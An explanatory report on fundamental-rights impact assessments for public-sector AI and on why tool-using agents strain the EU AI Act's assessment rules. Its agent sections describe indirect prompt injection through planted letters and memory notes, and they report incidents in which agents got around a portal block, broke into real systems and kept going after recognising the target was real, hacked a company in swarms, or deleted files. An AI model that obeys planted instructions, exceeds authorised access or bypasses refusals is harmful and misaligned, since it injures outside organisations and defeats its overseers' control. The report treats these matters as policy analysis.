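*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025) draws on interviews with 38 people about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits (including housing). Eleven worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both. The other twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The interviews focused on systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, after the EU had adopted the AI Act but before its duties for high-risk systems applied.

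None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks. The omission did not breach the Act, so the finding is a baseline, not a rate of non-compliance.

Many of them did something informal instead. One deployer of a tool that searches for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin said it was an "unspoken premise" that the tool does not compromise the rights to asylum and a fair trial. A provider of employment software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. Such meetings may catch more problems than a form would, but without a record, nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

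One system apparently had no assessment of any kind. It estimates whether a complaint to the police, such as a report of theft, is false. One expert told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that the police had not assessed it because they believed it processed no personal data. Another expert thought it did. If the second expert is right, the police skipped the whole assessment because they got one preliminary question wrong.

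Canada's federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs), so outsiders can count them. Compliance seems to have started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one AIA had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023), and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 across the government in August 2024.

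The federal government released its AI Register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies. Dividing 22 by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because many of these systems may not need an AIA. The register includes early projects, and 86% of its systems are for internal use, so many may play no part in decisions about clients. To calculate the rate, someone would have to work out which of the 409 systems the directive covers.

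The public can object to a system before launch only if its AIA has been published by then. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists when AIAs are released among the directive's challenges and risks. US federal agencies do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders usually cannot judge their quality.

### Which rights do they consider?

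The European interviews also covered the rights each system could affect. The table lists the rights that providers and deployers raised, sometimes only indirectly, and the most obvious right they did not identify as at risk.

| Area | Interviews, including experts | Rights that providers and deployers raised | Right that they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, effective remedy | Asylum |
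| Education | 6 | Privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, gender equality, children's and disabled people's rights, good administration, effective remedy | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, gender equality, disabled people's rights, effective remedy | Freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Non-discrimination, effective remedy | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
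| Public benefits | 9 | Privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, gender equality, rights of children, older and disabled people, good administration, effective remedy | Social security and social assistance |

In most of these areas, the assessments omit the right that the service exists to provide. A housing office following this pattern would discuss bias and applicants' data, but might never mention that the software could leave an eligible family without a flat.

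However, people can notice a harm without naming the right it affects. Several respondents in education said their software might misjudge a child's reading ability, but none mentioned the right to education. One provider in public benefits mentioned a possible loss of income. Failing to name the right still matters in a method like Mantelero's, where the assessor rates each right separately and so would not rate one that nobody had named.

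Some respondents ruled out a risk because a person makes the final decision. One provider in education saw no risk to any right because its system does not replace human judgement. The provider of a dialect detection system for asylum cases first said that the system posed no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that its results may influence the decision. An expert said that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, the authorities will presume that the applicant is lying. The provider had given its first answer after the interviewer prompted it, so asking about a specific right does not guarantee a careful answer.

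The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights does not claim that its sample is representative. It struggled to find suitable systems and people willing to talk, and it promised them anonymity, so readers cannot check most answers against a known system. Interviewees' memories may also differ from their organisations' written records. But the agency had found the same focus on data protection in 2020. The main change since then was greater awareness of discrimination, which did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

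### What evidence supports the answers?

Interviewees told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights about many safeguards, including anonymised data, bias tests, staff training and, above all, human oversight. In most cases, the agency could not tell why an organisation had chosen a safeguard, how well it worked, or whether anyone had tested it.

Some organisations lacked the data for a good test. One asylum authority uses AI to find security-related information in hearings and sends reports to the security services. It never hears what became of those reports, so it cannot work out how often the system raises a false alarm.

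An employment provider used applicants' nationality to test for ethnic bias because CVs often omit ethnicity. The provider admitted that nationality was a poor substitute. It would miss discrimination against citizens who belong to an ethnic minority. A deployer in the same field chose a bias measure that was easy to explain, but said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". An assessment that reports only one measure should therefore explain the choice.

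Even a formal audit may not settle whether a system is biased. The deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour, including violence and reoffending, reported that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system uses. An expert said the same system appeared to assign higher risk to Roma prisoners. Both could be right if ethnicity is not one of the variables, because the system could still disadvantage Roma prisoners through other facts about their past. The interviews do not resolve this, and other people could investigate it only if the audits were public.

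*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses Canada's published documents to examine a single case, the AIA for a system that sorts temporary resident visa applications from people outside Canada. The system groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers still check whether those applicants are admissible, and only officers can refuse anyone. The AIA rated the system Level II, or moderate impact.

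Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer, so the form has little space for evidence. The AIA states that the department has procedures for testing bias, correcting data and recording when officers override the system, but many of the underlying documents are not public. It gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses or how its sorting affects the outcome.

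The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only favourable findings. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because people in a group that the software rarely approves could wait longer and depend more on an officer's judgement. A comparison of waiting times and refusals by nationality would be better evidence than the fact that the software never refuses anyone.

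The National Research Council's peer review contains more evidence than the AIA. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple tests, and explains how the developers trained it, checked it and dealt with the small number of refusals in the training data. The reviewers mainly examined the modelling and said much less about how officers make decisions, so the public has better evidence about the model than about what happens to applicants.

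Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Only about 160 posts (5%) belonged to the three topics specific to these visas. In them, applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and described delays that threatened job offers and family visits. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once. These posts are good evidence that delay and refusal can do serious harm, but they don't show that the sorting system caused it, because applicants cannot see how the system handled their case.

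### What do developers publish about agents?

A deployer assessing an agent would normally start with the developer's documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was publicly available for 30 agents at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found with the help of AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in other software and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming. Either the product had to attract substantial public interest, or its developer had to be prominent or worth at least a billion dollars.

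The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, such as built-in guardrails, isolation from other systems, internal safety results and testing by outsiders. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on these eight items.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries | No public information |
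|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

The gaps were largest for business workflow agents, which an organisation such as the housing office might well buy. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Some of the 30 agents share a developer. Nine of the 30 had published capability scores, so a buyer could find information about an agent's capability more often than about its safety.

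Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system card, a published account of the developer's tests and the risks it found: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two. Other developers mostly relied on documents about the underlying model, which do not cover a particular agent's tools and permissions.

An entry can also contain very little. HubSpot had an outside firm test the security of its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. A deployer could truthfully write in its assessment that the product had been independently tested without knowing what the testers found. The index measures openness rather than safety, because a developer that published alarming test results would fill the entry just as well as one that published good results.

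The researchers ran no tests, and a blank in the index means only that they found nothing public in English or Mandarin. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and shown the results to customers in private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also left out agents built for a single field, so the index does not cover specialised products for housing offices.

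### Does self-assessment change anything?

Critics call self-assessment a formality because the organisation that wants to use a system also decides whether its risks are acceptable. This criticism fits one employment deployer, which measured bias by gender and age. The exercise raised staff awareness but led to no new policy or process. Commercial pressure may be weak too, since one provider said its customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify internal guidelines. However, an expert who assesses systems for clients reported that many ask for checks that the AI Act does not require.

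The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights concluded that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight. Such oversight would help with the conflict of interest but less with missing knowledge, because many of these systems are new and the agency acknowledges that overseers do not yet know enough about their effects either.

Thinking about risks also led some deployers to act. A school deployer realised that its software might underrate the reading ability of children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register these children as second-language learners. An employment deployer replaced applicants' addresses in its data with their distance to the workplace, because an address can reveal social class. Neither example shows that a formal assessment prompted the action, and the agency does not report whether the school's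 provider made the requested changes.

A review can succeed even if the system stays the same. The National Research Council recommended that the Canadian immigration department try more complex models for sorting visa applications. The department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain, but the review made it give a reason that others can dispute.

Cases in which an assessment stopped a system are harder to find, and the agency's account of current practice contains none. One expert pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The expert said that nobody seems to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights, and that it would probably have been abandoned if they had. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because no such assessment took place.

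Successful assessments may also leave fewer traces. If a department abandons a system during design because of what its assessment finds, it may never publish the assessment, and there will be no rejected applicants to post about the system on Reddit. But organisations with poor assessments have good reason to decline interviews. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The examples from schools and recruitment suggest that self-assessment can be more than a formality, but there is much less evidence that it usually prevents harm.

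Better records would make it possible to find out. The housing office could keep the pre-assessment version of its system and record each change with the finding that led to it. If it replaced the single box for monthly income after talking to a mother with irregular shifts, an outsider could compare how the two versions rank families like hers.

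## Why are tools and multi-step action hard to assess in advance?

Officials can describe what the housing office's ranking software does before launch, even if they test it badly. Suppose the office also buys an agent that reads applicants' emails, checks their documents, updates their records and offers viewings. This agent is harder to describe in advance, because much of what an assessor would want to record depends on choices the agent makes while running.

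### Uses that nobody can list

An assessment usually starts from a list of uses. With the ranking software, the provider fixes the task and an official only decides when to run it. With an agent, the official sets the task by typing in a goal. Ali and colleagues place software on a scale by how much of a task's "what" and "how" the system decides at run time, from programs that repeat scripted clicks and keystrokes to agentic systems.

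Suppose an officer tells the agent to clear the backlog of incomplete applications by Friday. The agent could ask applicants for the missing papers, copy the missing figures from last year's files, or close the applications. Any of these would clear the backlog and count as administrative support, but families would lose their place in the queue if the agent closed their applications. The provider could not have foreseen this instruction, and the officer may not have thought about the different ways to carry it out.

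General-purpose software has always had unforeseen uses; no spreadsheet company could list everything its customers calculate. But someone using a spreadsheet to work through a backlog of cases would still close each one personally, and might hesitate before closing the first. An agent takes over these steps, so it can act on a vague goal before anyone has clarified it.

Listing sequences of actions instead of uses doesn't help much. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible sequences, even ignoring the wording of its messages. Most would be pointless, and an assessor could group the rest, but would have to guess which ones the agent is likely to follow.

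### Abilities that come from tools

The model's abilities are also hard to assess in advance because they depend on what the office connects to it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that some scaffolds expand the actions a model can take, while others, such as memory and planning modules, improve its performance. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, warned that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change.

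If the housing agent can only read records, it may misreport a family's income in an email, but the record stays correct. If it can also edit records, it could enter the wrong income, which the ranking software would then use. A test of the model alone would not distinguish the two cases.

Combining tools also creates new abilities. Reading medical notes within an office is routine, and so is emailing people outside it, but an agent that can do both can send a family's medical notes to a stranger. An assessor who rated each tool separately could find both acceptable and miss this risk. Assessing combinations means checking many more cases, since twelve tools form 66 pairs and some harms require three or more tools.

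Permissions also determine what ordinary software can do, but there a programmer has to write the code that passes data from one function to another, and a reviewer can read that code. An agent can make the connection itself during a run. A web browser is especially hard to assess because it is one entry on the list of tools but gives access to millions of services that other people run.

### How errors accumulate

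The evidence for a system like the ranking software concerns single decisions: how often it wrongly rejects a family. An agent's job consists of many steps, and a high success rate at each step can still mean a fairly low success rate for the whole job. Suppose one application takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that every step is right is:

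0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About 60% of runs would succeed. For 95% to succeed, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Both conditions matter a lot. In every row of this table, the agent makes errors in 1% of steps on average, before any correction.

| How the errors occur | Share of 50-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently, with none corrected | 60% |
| Independently, with half corrected in time | 78% |
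| Independently, with four in five corrected in time | 90% |
| Only in 2% of applications, where half the steps go wrong, with none corrected | 98% |
| Never more than one in the same run, with none corrected | 50% |

Errors that cluster make the overall figure look better, but the failing 2% may all be the same kind of case, such as families whose documents are in a language the agent reads poorly. Nearly every run would fail for these families, and the overall figure would hide this, much as the ranking software's low average error rate hid its errors with large families.

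An early mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. If the 99% applies to steps taken while everything so far is correct, the chance of a flawless run is still about 60%, because a run has already failed at its first error, but the damage grows as the run continues. For example, an agent that reads a weekly income as a monthly one at step 3 may do every later calculation correctly and still send the family a wrong refusal at step 50. Reid and colleagues say that early errors compound in this way in long-term planning, where nobody has a correct answer to check the plan against, whereas errors in programming surface quickly.

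Recovery can raise the success rate considerably. If the agent submits a form and gets an error message, it can correct the date and try again. This works only if the agent notices the error and the step is reversible. The office can apologise for a wrong refusal, but by then another family may have the flat. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects press reports of developers who said that the model had deleted their files and databases without authorisation. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but trying again will not restore a deleted database that has no backup.

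Engineers have long used the same multiplication for machines whose parts must all work, but they know how many parts the machine has. An agent chooses the number of steps as it goes, and recovering from errors adds more, so the assessor does not know whether 50 is the right exponent.

### Text that redirects the agent

An agent's language model receives both the officer's request and the application as text, and has to work out which is an instruction and which is data, a distinction assessors tend to assume. An applicant, or someone posing as one, could attach a letter containing a sentence that tells the agent to mark all the documents as verified. If the agent complies, it is acting on the letter writer's instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Ali and colleagues include it among the known harms of agents. The injected text can be in anything a tool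 returns, including a web page or a database record.

An agent can be redirected even without an attacker. A file might contain an old instruction for staff to forward all enquiries to a colleague who has since left. A new employee would probably ask about it, but an agent might start forwarding emails without asking.

Attackers have fed harmful input to ordinary software for decades, and programmers can often stop it from doing harm by making the software treat whatever a user types strictly as data. This is much harder with an agent, because it has to act on some of what it reads. When an applicant writes "please move my viewing to Tuesday", the agent is supposed to move the viewing. Anyone whose text the agent may read can therefore influence its actions, and the office cannot name all of these people beforehand.

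### Memory and updates

Results from a test before launch apply to later use only if the system stays much the same, but an agent with memory changes as it works. Suppose an officer tells it that payslips from a certain employer are often forged, and it saves this as a note. For months afterwards, it asks everyone who works for that employer for extra proof of income. Testing before launch could not have revealed this, because the note did not exist yet. Two offices that start with the same product could be treating similar families differently within a year. An agent can also save a planted instruction and keep following it in later runs.

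Systems that learn during use already had this problem, and Canada's questionnaire includes a question about it. But an agent's notes can change its behaviour while the model stays the same, and engineers usually think of learning as a change to the model. An office that checked only the model's version number would find nothing to reassess.

The model and the tools may also change without the office doing anything. The housing agent might use a language model that its supplier accesses over the internet and an outside service that confirms applicants' earnings, and either company could update its product without telling the office. When an ordinary program receives data in an unexpected format, it often stops with an error message. An agent may instead adapt and carry on, and if it misinterprets the new format, nobody gets a warning. Even a small change might matter, since Reid and colleagues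 note that language models are sensitive to small differences in the wording of their instructions. A tool supplier that rewrote the description of its tool could therefore change when the agent uses the tool.

### Effects that no single agent has

Even a careful assessment of the office's own agent may reveal little about what happens when it interacts with other agents. Suppose 400 applicants have personal agents, each of which books the earliest viewing it can find and cancels if a better flat appears. The office's agent accepts the bookings. The calendar fills with appointments that nobody will keep, and a family that phones the office cannot get a viewing. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem, because none of them malfunctioned.

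Ali and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that most failures in multi-agent systems come from how people specify the work and how the agents coordinate, rather than from an individual agent's reasoning. An organisation's control over these causes depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The booking problem arises in an open environment. The office could limit how often anyone may cancel, but it cannot change the applicants' agents or inspect their instructions.

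Reid and colleagues also warn that groups of agents could acquire collective abilities that none of their members has and that nobody approved, though they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on such failures. Two incidents in 2026 show at least that groups of agents can act against outsiders on a large scale. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes Hugging Face's description of "many thousands of individual actions" spread across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Earlier that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, according to Fortune (2026). Neither report shows that a single agent could not have done the same damage, so the incidents are better evidence of scale than of new collective abilities.

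Software programs have interacted in surprising ways for years, as when trading programs trigger one another's sales. But each trading program works in one kind of market, where the exchange can suspend trading, while agents that send emails and fill in web forms can interact almost anywhere.

### Organisations that nobody listed

An assessor listing the people an AI system might affect would normally include those it makes decisions about and those who work with it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached organisations in neither group.

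On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Medicare portal also blocked the agent from some information, and the agent found a way around the block.

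OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor but objected to the unauthorised access.

The goal was harmless. An assessor who read only the request to research medical spending would probably have expected wrong figures to be the main risk, and would have had no reason to list the agency that runs the portal. Recovering from a failed step by trying another route helps an agent finish more tasks, but here the failed step was a refusal, and nobody had authorised the other route. A test that counted only completed tasks could have recorded this run as a success.

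Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to find hidden information on fictional networks. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in all.

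Four of the six runs were against a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. The model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a different model published harmful software on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one belonging to a security company that the model had never targeted. In the remaining run, a third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The model in the first four runs also recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

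Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct doesn't match what people intend. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells the models, and the four runs that continued are some evidence against it. Either way, an impact assessment would have been wrong, because it would have repeated both companies' sincere belief that the agent had no internet access.

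The incidents are weak evidence of how often a purchased agent would do such things. Anthropic asked the models to break into computers in its tests, and ran them without the safeguards it adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The OpenAI agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its model was unreleased. Such events may also be too rare for an ordinary test to find. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including one. These figures also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since four of the six runs came from the same scenario.

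Outsiders affected by an agent may not notice either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not detected the intrusions. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, and its staff confirmed the weakness in the portal five days later. As with wrongful rejections, a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

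## Do the existing requirements cover agents, and what has new guidance added?

ISO/IEC, the European Union and the governments of Canada and the United States wrote their main requirements for AI systems in general. An agent is an AI system, so the requirements apply to it. The European Commission writes in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* that agents are not a separate category in EU law, but that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

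A rule can apply to an agent without requiring anyone to document what makes the agent dangerous. For example, someone could fill in every section of an assessment of the housing office's agent without stating whether it can delete a record.

### The common requirements, one by one

Most of the rules share seven requirements. In the table, "as written" means the text already calls for the information an assessor needs about an agent. "By interpretation" means the information fits under the heading, but an assessor could omit it and still comply. A "gap" means no heading calls for it.

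| Requirement | Does it cover an agent? | What an assessor could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | By interpretation | Tasks the agent takes on by itself while pursuing a permitted goal |
| Capabilities | By interpretation | Permissions, and what several tools can do together |
| Deployment environment | By interpretation | Outside systems that the agent can reach |
| Affected people | As written for people; a gap for organisations | Owners of the websites and databases that the agent contacts |
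| Foreseeable misuse | Largely as written in the AI Act; a gap in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 | Instructions that outsiders hide in emails or documents |
| Human oversight | As written | Which actions must wait for approval |
| Updating | By interpretation for a new tool; a gap for changes that nobody decides to make | The agent's saved notes, and suppliers' unannounced updates |

The provider might describe the housing agent's purpose as "administrative support", which covers both asking for missing papers and closing an incomplete application. ISO/IEC 42005 also has a heading for unintended uses, but closing the application isn't clearly unintended, so an assessor could leave it out.

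For capabilities, Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with other software. A provider could truthfully write "connects to the office's case management system" without saying whether the agent can edit records or only read them. The deployment environment headings in 42005, such as area, languages and constraints, suit software that stays where the organisation installs it. They fit an agent with a web browser less well, because its technical environment includes every site it can open.

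The rules cover affected people better, since the FRIA extends to those who have never dealt with the office. A separate rule protects people who exchange messages with an agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI system, as Legal 500 notes. But Article 27 covers only people and groups, so it leaves out organisations such as the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered.

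If an applicant plants an instruction in a letter, that arguably counts as misuse under the AI Act's definition, but not under the narrower one in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005. Neither definition quite fits an agent that bypasses a block on its own initiative, because nobody has misused it. An assessor could still record this as a failure or a foreseeable risk.

The human oversight requirement comes closest to being designed for agents. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context, and the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene or stop it. But a stop button helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and an agent could send 200 wrong refusals before an officer reads one. The article does not list actions that need approval beforehand.

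Canada's rule on updating is clearer than most, because a department must review its assessment when a system's functionality changes, such as when it gains a payment tool. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must update its assessment only if it "considers" that something has changed. Neither rule works well when an agent saves a note about one employer's payslips and starts treating applicants differently, because nobody has decided to change anything.

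### When is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

Under EU law, only high-risk systems need a technical file from the provider and a FRIA from a public deployer. The most important question for an agent that can do many jobs is therefore whether it is classified as high-risk.

The fullest answer comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the final version was due to be adopted at the end of the year.

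Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider's materials present an agent as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem its purpose to include those uses, and the agent will be high-risk. This applies particularly where the agent's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes it.

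For example, if a supplier advertised an agent for "any office task" and showed it sorting benefit claims in a demonstration video, the agent would be high-risk even if the terms forbade that use. Another agent, even with the same model and tools, would probably not be high-risk if its supplier sold it for calendars and correspondence and stated in all its materials that customers must not use it to judge anyone's eligibility for benefits.

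Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification. Suppose one agent reads payslips, another calculates income and a third recommends who should get a flat. The European Commission would treat the three as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It explicitly applies this principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A tool that only books viewings could stay outside that system, but only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision.

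Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the class either, so the housing office could not make its agent low-risk by having an officer click "approve" at the end. A provider may, however, cite human involvement as evidence that the agent only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which is one way to qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3).

The draft deals well with suppliers that want to sell an agent for any use without accepting responsibility, but less well with staff who gradually find new uses for one. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, but they still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment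 to count as high-risk. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

An agent that enters a high-risk area without being told to is even harder to classify. For example, an officer may tell an agent to clear a backlog, and the agent may start deciding whose documents prove eligibility, although neither the provider nor the office intended this. Under the Commission's draft, the provider is responsible if it marketed the agent without consistent limits. If the limits were clear and the agent exceeded them, it is unclear how the draft applies, because classification still depends on what somebody intended. Schnurr likewise considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

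### Is a new tool a substantial modification?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new after a substantial modification and needs another conformity assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

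Whether adding a tool is a substantial modification therefore depends on what it lets the agent do and whether the provider has already assessed it. Suppose the housing agent is high-risk and its provider assessed it with read-only access to applicants' records. Giving it permission to edit those records would probably be a substantial modification, because the agent could then enter false incomes, which affects its accuracy and the oversight it needs. Adding a tool that converts dates between formats probably would not be. If the provider had tested the editing tool before sale and described it in the conformity assessment, switching it on later would not be a substantial modification either.

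Schnurr gives a new ability to use external tools and operate more autonomously as an example of a change that may affect compliance. He suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including:

- fine-tuning or other changes to the model;
- added tools, data sources or scaffolds, and new system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model);
- changes to filters and other safeguards;
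- changes to human oversight, or to who is responsible for monitoring.

This list is useful for agents because three of its four items can change while the model stays the same, but it is one scholar's proposal. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among those still planned. For now, the nearest official help is the Commission's guide to product rules, the Blue Guide. Schnurr's rule of thumb, based on that guide, is that a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, so that the product needs new protection. The Blue Guide also lets the manufacturer keep earlier tests of anything the change does not affect, so adding a tool does not necessarily require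 repeating every test.

The word "foreseen" gives providers an incentive to describe future changes broadly. A provider might write in its conformity assessment that customers will connect "tools of their choice", then argue that it had foreseen every later connection, though it had tested none of them. The Act is stricter about systems that continue to learn, since the provider must determine the changes in advance and document them. The Commission could apply the same standard to tools in its guidelines, so that a provider could rely only on the tools and permissions it had assessed.

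A change to one system can also affect others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and others use the rating to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. The rating system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system may now receive ratings outside the range on which its own provider validated it, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Linked agents could have the same problem.

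As a safeguard, he suggests periodically checking whether many small updates amount to a substantial modification. He generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that fear of new paperwork doesn't stop companies from improving their products. This position would suit companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. The argument still has some force, because a supplier that delays a security update to avoid an assessment makes the agent less safe.

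### When does the deployer become the provider?

An organisation that connects a tool to a purchased agent does not automatically become its provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, there are three ways for a deployer or another third party to take on the provider's duties:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
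- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Whether connecting the agent to a new tool changes its purpose depends on what the housing office wants the agent to do with that tool. If the office buys the agent for calendars and correspondence, then connects it to applicants' records and has it judge whether families qualify for a flat, the office has changed the purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has written no code. If it connected the records only so that the agent could address people by the right name, the purpose would probably stay the same.

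Becoming the provider would be a heavy burden for the office, which would need the technical documentation, tests and conformity assessment that Article 11 and the rest of the Act require, for software it did not build. It could not rely on the model developer's compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publish material on how their models comply, but AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that this work does not cover another company's agent.

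Article 25 requires the original provider to help by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same exclusion that keeps an agent out of the high-risk class can therefore leave the office with all the duties and no right to the original provider's help. If the original provider allowed high-risk uses, it would have to do the conformity assessment itself, and the office would remain a deployer.

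There may be another way to get the information, because companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the help the provider needs. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has prohibited high-risk use must still give this help. He also notes that the Act doesn't appear to require the office to tell the original provider about the modification. A supplier with thousands of online customers may therefore never learn that one of them uses its system to judge eligibility.

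An office could easily take on these duties by accident, because a member of staff can connect a database in an afternoon, before anybody asks a lawyer. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* recommends a documented procedure for deciding when a change meets the Act's test. It also describes each new tool connection as in effect "a new regulatory surface", since the connection may bring in other laws, such as those on data protection or cybersecurity. The housing office could require someone to record what a tool is for, and whether the supplier's instructions allow that use, before anyone connects it.

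### What the EU code of practice says about tools

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses tools more directly than the AI Act does. *EU AI Act FAQ*, an unofficial summary of the Commission's answers, points to the code's appendices on autonomy and tool integration. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere.

The relevant chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". It lists a model's ability to use tools and its access to them as possible sources of risk. Signatories should test a model with scaffolds and tools like those it is expected to be used with. They should also update their report to the AI Office if access to additional tools materially changes what the model can do.

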